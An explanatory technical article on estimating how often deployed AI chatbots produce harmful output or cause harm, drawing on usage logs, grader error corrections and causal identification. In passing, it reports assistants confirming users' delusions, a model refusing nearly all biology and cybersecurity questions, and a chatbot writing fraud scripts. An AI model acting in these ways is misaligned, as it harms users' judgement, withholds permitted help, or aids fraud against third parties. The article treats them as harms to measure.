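# Estimating harm rates of a deployed AI system from its usage logs, and how user self-selection biases the estimates

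## What a harm rate is and what a log can say about it

A usage log is the stored record of what people asked an AI system and what the system answered. Companies use these logs to estimate harm rates, meaning how often the system produces harmful output or how often somebody comes to harm because of it. To estimate the rate for the model that produced the log, a company mostly needs to read a sample of conversations. Estimation is harder before a release, when a company has, say, a month of logs from its current model and must judge how often a nearly finished successor would do harm. Statisticians call this problem off-policy evaluation or off-policy estimation. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) defines it as estimating the value of a target policy from data that a different "logging policy" collected.

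Harm rates are usually very small, but they apply to very large numbers of queries. If a model answers a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, the model produces one harmful output a day on average (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026). The chance of at least one on any particular day is about 63%. Because the rates are so small, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study that replays old conversations with a new model, reports them per 100,000.

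### One record in the log

The usual picture of a log record comes from websites. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, worked with the front page of Yahoo, where each visit left three things behind: some information about the user, the article on display, and whether the user clicked. A chatbot's log has much the same shape. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, describe it with five letters:

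- $X$ is the context, everything the model received before it answered: the system prompt, earlier turns, files, tool results.
- $A$ is the model that answered.
- $M$ is the output.
- $Y$ is the outcome, a number between 0 and 1. For a harm rate it is normally 1 if the interaction was harmful and 0 if it was not.
- $U$ is the latent user state: intent, skill, vulnerability and whatever else about the person matters but appears nowhere in the log.

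Yahoo's servers recorded clicks automatically, but nothing does the same for harm. Apart from an occasional thumbs-down, $Y$ stays blank until a grader (a person or another model) reads the conversation and labels it. $M$ also needs care, because language models generate text partly at random and the record holds a single draw. *Estimating Tail Risks* repeatedly put 313 requests from a benchmark of forbidden questions to models, and many more of the requests eventually produced a harmful answer than one try each would have suggested. A harmless record therefore does not show that the model is harmless in that context. The record also does not contain the answer another model would have given, or how the user would have reacted to it. Li and colleagues had the same problem with articles that the page never displayed.

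The absence of $U$ causes most of the difficulties with self-selection. Suppose two people ask a chatbot which dose of a common sedative is dangerous. One is a nurse and the other means to poison a relative. $X$ and $M$ can be identical in both cases, while the consequences are very different. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes this problem in search advertising. Its model of the Bing search engine includes a variable for the user's intent, which affects the query and, separately, the clicks. The researchers could write equations for the parts Microsoft had built, but not for the user, whose workings were undocumented.

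### Harmful output and caused harm

A harmful output is an answer that breaks a stated standard, and a grader can judge it from the text. Caused harm is damage in the world that would not have happened without the output. Either can occur without the other. A model may give a dangerous recipe to someone who never uses it, or an unobjectionable answer to someone who uses it to cause serious harm.

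Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) faced this gap in *Who's in Charge?* when they searched 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, judgements or actions. Severe potential for distorting beliefs, for instance where the assistant confirmed a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Signs that a distorted belief had taken hold, such as a user acting on it, appeared in 0.048%. Dividing one figure by the other would be a mistake, because the search for such signs also covered conversations with only moderate potential. Sharma and colleagues regard the 0.048% as probably a lower bound, since a person who acts on bad guidance may never return to the chat to mention it. But the figure could also overstate the harm the chatbot caused. In the most common pattern they saw, users actively sought out the distortion and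 built on it, and some of those users might have come to believe the same things without a chatbot.

Whether one answer caused one injury depends on what would have happened to the same person without that answer, given everything that did happen. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call this a counterfactual question and distinguish it from interventional questions, which are about what would happen if a whole population got one treatment or another. In their example, someone who will win $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly calls heads and loses. Calling heads is generally no worse than calling tails, so the interventional effect is zero. But this coin came down tails, so the person would have won $10,000 by calling tails. Counterfactual questions usually require stronger assumptions, often ones that nobody can test. Companies mostly want to learn from their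 logs how much harm there would be overall with a different model, which is an interventional question.

### Turns, conversations and users

A rate needs a denominator, and published figures use at least three. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figures for emotional reliance on the chatbot were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. For suicidal planning or intent they were 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, although the definitions differ slightly because the message count also included implicit signs. The per-user figures are therefore three to seven times the per-message figures for the same traffic. All of these figures describe the users' state, not how often ChatGPT produced harmful output or caused harm.

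Converting a harm rate from one denominator to another requires knowing how harmful turns are distributed across conversations and users. If each turn independently has one chance in 10,000 of being harmful, a conversation of 20 turns has about a 0.2% chance of containing a harmful turn, and a user with 30 such conversations in a month has nearly a 6% chance of encountering one. But harm tends to cluster. If a few users account for nearly all the harmful turns, the rate per user falls far below 6%, even with the same rate per turn. Rates per user also depend on the time window, because more people will encounter at least one harmful turn in a month than in a week.

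A harm rate also depends on how the analyst draws the sample. Williams and colleagues sampled user turns uniformly, so longer conversations were more likely to enter their sample, and they graded only the assistant's final reply. Sharma and colleagues rated whole conversations. The two sets of figures would not be comparable even if both groups used the same standard of harm.

Any overall rate is also an average over different kinds of use. In the Claude.ai data, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. If people with relationship troubles replaced programmers, the overall rate would rise without any change in the model.

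### Three harm rates

A simple example helps to keep apart three quantities that people easily confuse. Picture a company whose system handles 1,000,000 conversations in a month. Of these, 10,000, or 1%, come from ill-intentioned users, people who want help with something harmful. The log does not mark which ones they are. The company has an older model, model A, and a newer one, model B, and to begin with model A answers everybody. (The italic $A$ in the notation is the variable "which model answered"; "model A" is one of its values.)

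The **current harm rate** is the share of present traffic that is harmful under the model now in use. The **harm rate under assignment** is the rate if the company gave all of its current users model B. The **harm rate after release** is the rate in model B's own traffic, once users have chosen whether to use it and what for. Write $p_{\text{ill}}(B)$ for the probability that a conversation with an ill-intentioned user turns out harmful when model B answers, $p_{\text{ord}}(B)$ for the same probability with everybody else, and likewise for model A. Then:

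| Quantity | Formula in the example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Current harm rate | $0.01\,p_{\text{ill}}(A) + 0.99\,p_{\text{ord}}(A)$ | Sampling and labelling |
| Harm rate under assignment | $0.01\,p_{\text{ill}}(B) + 0.99\,p_{\text{ord}}(B)$ | Off-policy estimation |
| Harm rate after release | $s\,p_{\text{ill}}(B) + (1-s)\,p_{\text{ord}}(B)$ | Off-policy estimation and a forecast of what users will do |

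Here $s$ is the share of model B's conversations that come from ill-intentioned users. It may be well above 1% if model B is better at what they want, or below 1% if model B refuses them and they go elsewhere. The difference between the rate after release and the rate under assignment is $(s-0.01)\,(p_{\text{ill}}(B)-p_{\text{ord}}(B))$, which is zero only if $s$ stays at 1% or harm is equally likely with both kinds of user. This is a simplification, because people may also change what they ask, which changes the probabilities. When users can choose between the two models, the model with the lower raw rate in the log can even be the one with the higher rate under assignment.

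Only the current harm rate can be estimated by sampling alone, and a large sample with good labels estimates it quite well. The 0.048% in the Claude.ai study corresponds to about 720 of 1.5 million conversations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. Such a sample measures the harm rate of current traffic across all the models that serve it. About 60% of the conversations in the study used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rest used other models.

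Jin and Syrgkanis write the rate under assignment as $\mathbb{E}[Y(\mathrm{do}(A=a))]$, the average outcome if the full target population used model $a$. The rate after release has its own literature, on what researchers call performative prediction: the study of models whose deployment changes the data they then meet. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a family that learns that the number of books at home counts in a model of pupils' success, and goes out and buys books. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, write $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ for the data that arise when model $\phi$ is in service, and $\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))$ for the average loss of model $\theta$ on those data. With harm as the loss, the current rate is $\text{Risk}(\phi,\mathcal{D}(\phi))$, the rate under assignment is $\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))$,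 and the rate after release is

$$\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))\big].$$

The equation is a tautology, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say, but a useful one. The bracket holds everything that changes because users respond to the new model, and they point out that present data in general give no information about how another model would perform after deployment. But if users hardly notice a minor update, the bracket may be close to zero. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) still lists as a major concern that any deployment will shift the inputs, especially if users adapt to what the new model can do.

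### Policies and importance weights

In this literature, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each context. For a chatbot, the action is the output, so the policy is the model with its routing and safeguards. The logging policy is the one that produced the log, and the target policy is the one whose harm rate the company wants to estimate.

Taufiq (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, sets out the standard way of getting from one to the other, which is to reweight the records. Suppose that in some context model A gives a certain harmful answer with probability 0.004, and model B would give it with probability 0.001. Model B would produce that answer a quarter as often, so each time it appears in model A's log it should count for a quarter. This ratio is the importance weight,

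$$w = \frac{\text{probability of the output under the target policy}}{\text{probability of the output under the logging policy}},$$

and the estimated harm rate is the average of $w \times Y$ over the log. If model A never gives an answer that model B sometimes gives, there is no record to reweight, and the method has nothing to work with.

The idea reached AI systems through recommendations and advertising. Li and colleagues treated Yahoo's front page as a contextual bandit, a problem named after the slot machine. For each visitor, the system shows one article, records whether the visitor clicks, and learns nothing about the other articles. Bottou and colleagues then asked how Bing's advertising system would have performed if a different model had been in place when the data were collected. They used 22 million result pages from a five-week period in which Bing randomly varied the minimum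 score an advertisement needed for a prominent position. Their estimates of what would happen if the minimum fell by about 18% closely matched the results from a separate slice of traffic where Bing had actually lowered it. Two features of this study do not automatically carry over to chatbots. Bing randomized deliberately, with known probabilities, and Bottou and colleagues asked what would happen "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", which makes the answer a rate under assignment.

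### Arrows, interventions and confounders

Whether reweighting gives the right answer depends on what causes what. Researchers show this in a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In Jin and Syrgkanis's graph, the context and the model determine the output ($X \to M$ and $A \to M$), and the output affects the outcome ($M \to Y$). The user's hidden state affects both which model answers and the outcome ($U \to A$ and $U \to Y$). Bottou and colleagues would add an arrow from $U$ to $X$, because people's intentions shape what they type.

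An intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(A=a)$, sets the model to $a$ regardless of what the user would have picked. In the graph, it deletes every arrow that points into $A$, as Wang and colleagues explain, and leaves the others alone. The average outcome under $\mathrm{do}(A=\text{model B})$ can therefore differ from the average among people who chose model B, because those people may differ in $U$ from users as a whole.

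A variable such as $U$, which affects both the choice and the outcome, is called a confounder. Bottou and colleagues illustrate the problem with an old comparison of kidney stone treatments. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients, and a less invasive procedure in 83% of another 350. Yet surgery did better with both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had mostly sent patients with small stones, the easier cases, to the less invasive procedure, which made it look better than it was. The analysts could split the patients by stone size because it was in the records, but a usage log does not record the user's intent. A longer log reduces random error but leaves the confounding unchanged. Taufiq stresses that the effect of an action may be impossible to determine even with infinite data. Statisticians then say that the data do not identify the effect.

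Selection bias is a different problem from confounding, although "self-selection" in everyday speech covers both. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) distinguishes them by causal structure. Confounding comes from a common cause of the exposure and the outcome, while selection bias comes from looking only at cases that share a common effect. Suppose people tend to delete a conversation if they intended harm, and also if the answer alarmed them. Intent and output then both affect whether the record survives, so an analyst who sees only surviving records will find a relation between the two that does not hold among all conversations. The Williams study has a filter of this general sort, since it covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models and leaves out ChatGPT's temporary chats. Whether the filter biases the rates depends on whether the people who opt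 out, or who switch to a temporary chat for certain questions, differ in what they ask and what they do with the answers.

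## Labelling harmful outputs when harm is rare and graders err

Estimating even the current model's harm rate requires a label for every conversation in the sample. Companies get labels from automated graders, human reviewers and users. An automated grader, usually a language model applying a written standard, can label an entire log. Human reviewers are slower and cost more, so they read only a small part of the log, often conversations that an automated system has flagged. Users can report conversations, but someone who asked for help with a fraud and got it has no reason to do so, so reports are better for finding harmful conversations than for counting them.

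Analysts usually run an automated grader on every output and correct its errors using a smaller set of careful human labels, which they treat as the truth.

### From flags to a rate

Two numbers describe a grader that answers yes or no. Its sensitivity ($\text{Se}$) is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its specificity ($\text{Sp}$) is the share of harmless outputs that it lets pass. Let $\theta$ be the true harm rate and $p$ the apparent rate, meaning the share of all conversations that the grader flags. Some flags fall on harmful outputs and the rest are false alarms, so

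$$p = \text{Se}\,\theta + (1-\text{Sp})(1-\theta).$$

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, go through the remaining algebra. Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives $p = \theta(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1) + (1-\text{Sp})$, and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}.$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. The numerator subtracts the false-alarm rate from the apparent rate. Dividing by the denominator, known as Youden's $J$, scales the result up to allow for missed cases. $J$ is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate. When $J$ is 0, the apparent rate is the same whatever the true rate is, so the correction cannot recover the true rate.

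Suppose that 250 of the 1,000,000 conversations in a month's log are harmful, a true rate of 25 per 100,000, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.999. In round numbers, the grader produces this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,750 | 999,750 |
| Total | 1,200 | 998,800 | 1,000,000 |

The apparent rate is 120 per 100,000, almost five times the true rate of 25, and only one flag in six is correct. There are about 4,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so even at a specificity of 99.9%, false flags outnumber correct ones. With the correct error rates, the formula recovers the true rate from the apparent rate.

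### Why specificity matters most

If the analyst assumes a specificity of 0.9995 when it is really 0.999, the formula gives 87.5 per 100,000, three and a half times the true rate. An equal error in the other direction, to 0.9985, gives about −38 per 100,000, which is impossible. A far larger error in sensitivity changes the estimate less. Using 0.6 instead of the correct 0.8 gives 33 per 100,000.

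*Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) reanalyses a study whose result depended heavily on the test's false-positive rate. In April 2020, a research team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for demographic differences between the sample and the county, the team reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected. The evidence about the false-positive rate came from 401 samples known to be negative, of which 2 tested positive. That suggests a rate of about 0.5%, but the sample was too small to rule out 1.5%, at which false positives alone would account for all 50 positives. When Gelman and Carpenter included this uncertainty in the calculation, their 95% interval for the infection rate was 0 to 1.8%. They concluded that much of the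 uncertainty about the infection rate came from uncertainty about the false-positive rate.

The variance formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language-model graders shows why:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}\right].$$

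Here $n$ is the number of conversations graded, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful conversations in the human-labelled set used to measure the grader's errors. When harm is rare, $\theta^2$ is close to zero and makes the sensitivity term negligible, while $(1-\theta)^2$ is close to one and barely reduces the specificity term. In the example, reviewers would need to label more than 600,000 harmless conversations to bring the standard error from the specificity term down to 5 per 100,000. They could get the same precision without a grader by reading 100,000 randomly chosen conversations. Lee and colleagues find that, in general, a corrected grader has its greatest advantage over human labels alone when the true rate is near one half. The grader's remaining advantage here is that the company can reuse the same error rates every month, as long as they don't change.

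Sensitivity still matters, because an error in it scales the whole estimate. If the grader catches half as many harmful outputs as the analyst believes, the corrected rate is half the true rate. Gelman and Carpenter had this problem when they allowed error rates to vary between testing sites. They had only three studies of sensitivity and made weak assumptions about how much it varied, so they couldn't rule out that the test was missing most infections. As a result, the upper end of their interval for the infection rate rose to 16%.

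Small sets of labels also produce negative rates in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of language models that recommend films and products, estimated specificity from three labels for one catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this with a grader whose specificity was 0.968, so any apparent rate under 3.2% became zero. Harm rates are normally far below 3.2%, so a harm grader with that specificity would be nearly useless for estimating them. Replacing negative estimates with zero also makes an uninformative result look like evidence of no harm. Gelman and Carpenter's Bayesian approach instead restricts the rate to values between 0 and 1 from the start and reports the range of rates consistent with the data.

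### A gate that flags nothing

Graders in real use can miss far more than the 20% in the example. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. It compared the findings of human reviewers with the verdicts of the automated gate that passes or fails each conversation. In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring kinds of defect and the gate caught two of them, a recall (sensitivity) of 22% (95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). Pooling several batches gave a recall of about 18%. In another batch, of 100 conversations, the gate flagged nothing, while the reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects.

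With an apparent rate of zero, the numerator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is $\text{Sp}-1$, which can only be zero or negative, so the corrected estimate shows no defects however many there are. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that flags nothing cannot bound the true rate without human labels. That is a little too strong if reviewers have already measured the gate's sensitivity. If a grader that catches at least a fifth of harmful outputs flags none in a million conversations, the harm rate is very probably below 15 per million. But their gate had caught none of 23 confirmed defects, so its sensitivity could have been zero, and a gate with zero sensitivity and no false alarms flags nothing whatever the true rate.

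The cause was mostly how the model's findings were recorded and used. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. A language model also reviewed every conversation, and in a set of 220 it noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming the order. The scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalization), so 113 of the 114 were filed under "brand voice", and the scores did not affect the gate's decision. A harm grader could fail in the same way if its form had no category for, for example, a delusion that the assistant encourages gradually over many turns. Companies therefore need to measure the sensitivity of the whole process, up to the label that enters the count.

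The percentages themselves may not apply to harm rates. Most of the defects were service failures, such as losing track of the cart, although a few concerned allergens. The conversations came from a test generator that favoured long, complicated orders, where the gate was weakest. The 22% is a share of defect types, but the Rogan-Gladen formula requires a share of defective conversations.

The study also shows that human labels can be very inaccurate. Two people independently labelled 80 conversations without seeing the grader's output. One found 15 defective and the other found 9, but both marked only 8 of the same conversations. Zhang and colleagues judged that in seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect. If reviewers of harmful output miss cases at a similar rate, even a perfect correction based on their labels will underestimate the harm rate.

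### Labels from a review queue

When harm is rare, reviewers who read conversations at random spend almost all their time on harmless ones. Harm is much more common among flagged conversations. In the example, a sixth of the 1,200 flagged conversations are harmful, compared with one in 4,000 in the whole log. But using the rate among flagged conversations as an estimate for the log would overstate harm by a factor of nearly 700.

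The company can correct for this if it also reviews some unflagged conversations and knows the probability with which it picked each one. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that reviewers read conversation $i$, and $N$ the number of conversations in the log. The estimated rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{reviewed}} \frac{Y_i}{\pi_i},$$

so a harmful conversation that had a 1% chance of review counts as 100.

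Suppose the reviewers read all 1,200 flagged conversations and a random 1% of the others, about 11,200 in total. The flagged ones contribute 200 harmful conversations. About 60% of the time, the reviewers will find no harmful conversations in the unflagged sample, which gives an estimate of 20 per 100,000. If they find one, it counts as 100 and the estimate becomes 30. Over many repetitions the estimates average 25, with a standard error of about 7, compared with about 15 for reading 11,200 conversations drawn at random from the whole log. The method does not require the grader's sensitivity or specificity, because a poor grader makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. If the reviewers read only the flagged conversations, however, the 50 harmful conversations the grader missed have no chance of review, and weighting cannot correct for their absence.

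Often nobody set the sampling probabilities, and the analyst must estimate them from the recorded features of each case. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) describe such a problem in *proxymate*. Meta wanted to know what share of accounts on a messaging platform were scams. Experts had labelled about 42,000 accounts out of more than a million, but these came from a review queue in which flagged content was heavily over-represented. The scam rate was 31.9% among the labelled accounts and 3.0% after reweighting them to match the full set. Meta altered the published figures slightly for confidentiality but preserved their relative sizes.

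Darmon and colleagues do not regard the 3.0% as the true rate. Reweighting of this kind assumes that accounts with the same recorded features are equally likely to be scams whether or not they entered the queue. That is doubtful if whatever made someone flag an account is missing from those features. The weights also failed a check on the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

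which is roughly the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision. To take an invented case, if 1,000 of 42,000 labels have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is only about 2,000. At Meta the labelled accounts were concentrated in a small part of the range of features, so a few labels had to represent most of the platform. Darmon and colleagues warn that reweighting could not fully recover the population rate in these circumstances. They recommend collecting labels where they are scarce, reporting a range, or limiting the claim to the accounts that the labels cover well.

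Reweighting also made the graders look worse. Meta considered three substitutes for the experts: a larger-scale form of human review and two language models. The human review agreed strongly with the experts on the labelled accounts, but after reweighting its sensitivity was 17%. The two language models had sensitivities of 32% and 30%. All three did well on the kind of account that fills a review queue and badly on the rest, and Meta rejected them all. A harm grader's sensitivity can be overstated in the same way if it is measured on conversations that an earlier grader found.

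### Prediction-powered inference

A different way of combining many machine labels with a few human ones is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced under that name. Let $f(X)$ be the grader's label for a record $X$, here the whole conversation including the output. The grader reads $N$ conversations that have no human label, $\tilde X_1,\dots,\tilde X_N$, and another $n$ that do have one. The estimate is

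$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big).$$

The first term is the apparent rate. The second, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, is the grader's average error on the human-labelled conversations. If the grader flags 120 conversations per 100,000 and its flags exceed the human labels by an average of 95 per 100,000, the estimate is 120 − 95 = 25 per 100,000. The estimate is correct on average over repeated samples, however bad the grader is, and a standard confidence interval can be calculated from the variances of the two terms.

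Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the PPI formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) traces the same idea to causal inference as well, where researchers developed it to deal with missing data.

Prediction-powered inference may help little when harm is rare. Its precision depends mainly on how much the grader's errors vary. In the running example, 250 conversations in a million are harmful, and the grader is wrong about 1,050. The method would need about four times as many human labels as averaging the labels without the grader, for the same precision. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the grader's contribution by a factor $\lambda$ chosen to minimize the variance. In the example the best $\lambda$ is about one sixth, and using the grader reduces the number of human labels needed by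 about 13%. A grader with this many false alarms is more useful for deciding which conversations people should read.

The guarantee of correctness on average also requires the labelled and unlabelled conversations to come from the same distribution. Suppose a company measures its grader's errors on a set in which half the conversations are harmful, to have plenty of harmful examples. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.999, the grader flags about 40% of that set, 10 percentage points below the true rate. Prediction-powered inference adds those 10 points to the apparent rate for the log and estimates a harm rate of about 10%, when the true rate is 0.025%.

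Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan-Gladen correction would remain valid under this change, because it requires only that the grader's probability of flagging a harmful output, and its probability of flagging a harmless one, be the same in both sets. This helps when the sets differ only in their proportion of harmful cases. But the harmful cases in a queue may also be easier to recognize than others, as the fall in sensitivity at Meta suggests, and then neither method is safe without reweighting. Applying prediction-powered inference directly to the queue labels lowered one of Meta's estimates from 13.9% to 10.7%, still about three and a half times the reweighted estimate of 3.0%.

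### One grader, two models

Companies often use a grader to compare models, and one might hope that its errors would cancel out. If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models' outputs, the difference between the apparent rates is

$$p_B - p_A = J\,(\theta_B-\theta_A).$$

The difference shrinks but keeps its sign, provided that $J$ is positive. If the error rates differ between the models, the comparison can be badly wrong. Suppose models A and B each produce 25 harmful outputs per 100,000, and the grader catches 80% of them for both models. Its specificity is 0.999 on model A's outputs but 0.9995 on model B's, perhaps because model B's harmless answers contain fewer alarming words. The apparent rates are then 120 and 70 per 100,000. Model B's harm rate appears over 40% lower although the true rates are equal, and grading more conversations will make the company more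 confident in this error without correcting it.

Correcting both models' estimates with one set of error rates does not help. With model A's specificity applied to both, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives 25 for model A and −38 for model B. Mozer shows that prediction-powered inference has the same problem if the analyst pools the human labels to calculate one average error. The pooled correction is the same for both estimates, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining bias equals the difference between the grader's average errors on the two groups, and collecting more labels does not reduce it.

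Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where grader error reversed the result. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. With Mistral Large as the grader, the uncorrected comparison put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The grader's $J$ was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers but 0.38 on Qwen's. When Fiedler measured the error rates separately for each model, the Rogan-Gladen interval became too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true value.

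This was an unusually weak grader on a test of accuracy, and errors do not always differ so much between models. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* the grader came from the same company as one of the four models it assessed, yet its average error on that model's items was almost the same as on the others. A company can only learn whether its own grader's errors differ between models by having people label outputs from each one. If a model is not yet deployed, the company must first generate outputs from it.

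## The causal conditions under which a log identifies a harm rate

Even perfect labels describe only the answers in the log. To estimate model B's harm rate under assignment from another model's log, an analyst must also work out how the people in the log would have fared with model B's answers. Let $\pi_B(m\mid x)$ be the probability that model B gives output $m$ in context $x$. The rate is

$$\theta_B=\sum_x P(x)\sum_m \pi_B(m\mid x)\;\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x,\mathrm{do}(M=m)].$$

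The log supplies $P(x)$, the frequency of each context, and the company can compute $\pi_B$ from model B itself. The last factor is the average outcome if everybody who sent context $x$ received answer $m$. In its place, the log contains $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x,M=m]$, the average among the people who actually received that answer, who may not be typical of everybody who sent $x$.

The log identifies the harm rate, and the analyst can use the second average in place of the first, if four conditions hold: consistency, overlap, no interference between users, and no open back-door path between output and outcome.

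### Consistency

Consistency means that the outcome recorded with an answer is the one that would have followed if the company had deliberately given that answer. A log meets this condition if one frozen version of a model gave every answer and the stored text is exactly what each user read.

The stored text can differ from what the user read. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, safeguards can block an answer after it has begun to stream, and a less capable model may then take over the request. If a log kept only the second model's answer, an analyst would attribute any harm the user did with the partial first answer to the harmless second one.

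One model name can also cover several versions. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, and its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's standard for distressed users. A log covering September and October that recorded only "default model" would mix two very different harm rates for conversations with these users.

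A model's name may also affect the outcome. If people trust a company's flagship model more, they may act on its advice more readily than on the same advice from an older model. Jin and Syrgkanis rule this out by assuming that the model affects the outcome only through its output.

### Overlap

The logging policy must have a positive probability of doing anything that model B might do in the same context. Two versions of a chatbot that differ only by light retraining meet this condition in principle if both sample from their whole vocabulary, because each then gives every possible text a positive probability, however small.

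When a company blocks a topic, the log cannot be used to estimate the harm rate the model would have without the block. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A log of such traffic contains almost no full answers from the model on these topics.

Ordinary sampling settings can break overlap less visibly. *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that Anthropic's models choose each token (a word or part of one) only from the most probable candidates, up to a cumulative probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999. Tokens outside that set have a logging probability of zero. Suppose the target policy is the same model without the cut-off. It would choose at least one token outside the set in up to 39% of 500-token answers if the threshold were 0.999, and in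 up to 99% if it were 0.99. Most of these choices would make no difference to harm, but the log cannot contain those exact answers.

### No interference between users

One user's outcome must not depend on the answers that other users receive. This condition is plausible when someone asks a chatbot to proofread a private letter. It fails if a user posts a dangerous answer on a forum where other users find it, or uses a fraud script the chatbot wrote on people who then ask the same chatbot whether the offer is genuine.

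Safeguards can cause interference as well. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns business customers that OpenAI may respond to suspicious traffic by suspending a whole organization's access to certain models, unless the organization gives each end user a separate identifier. A developer with an innocent request would then get an error message because of what a colleague had asked. Interference is a problem for off-policy estimation because the log shows the effects of an answer while everyone else was using model A, but under assignment everyone else would be using model B too.

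### Back-door paths and the adjustment formula

The remaining condition concerns confounding. A back-door path from the output to the outcome is a series of connected arrows that starts with an arrow into the output; the other arrows can point either way. Such a path can make certain answers and bad outcomes occur together even if the answers don't cause the outcomes.

An analyst can block a path by conditioning on a variable, which means comparing only records that share the same value. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* gives the rules. Conditioning on a common cause or on the middle link of a chain blocks the path through it. A collider, which is a variable that two arrows on the path point into, blocks the path unless the analyst conditions on it.

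A set of variables $Z$ meets the back-door criterion, as *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* states it, if $Z$ blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that the treatment affects. The treatment here is the output. The analyst can then use the adjustment formula,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\mathrm{do}(M=m)]=\sum_z P(z)\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid M=m,Z=z].$$

The ban on variables that the output affects rules out the user's next message, for example. A user writes "Thanks, that worked" because of the answer, so comparing only users who wrote it would remove part of the effect under study.

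Now take the graph of $X$, $U$, $A$, $M$ and $Y$, with an arrow $X\to Y$ added because the same answer can do different things in different contexts. Three back-door paths connect the output to the outcome:

- $M\leftarrow X\to Y$
- $M\leftarrow X\leftarrow U\to Y$
- $M\leftarrow A\leftarrow U\to Y$

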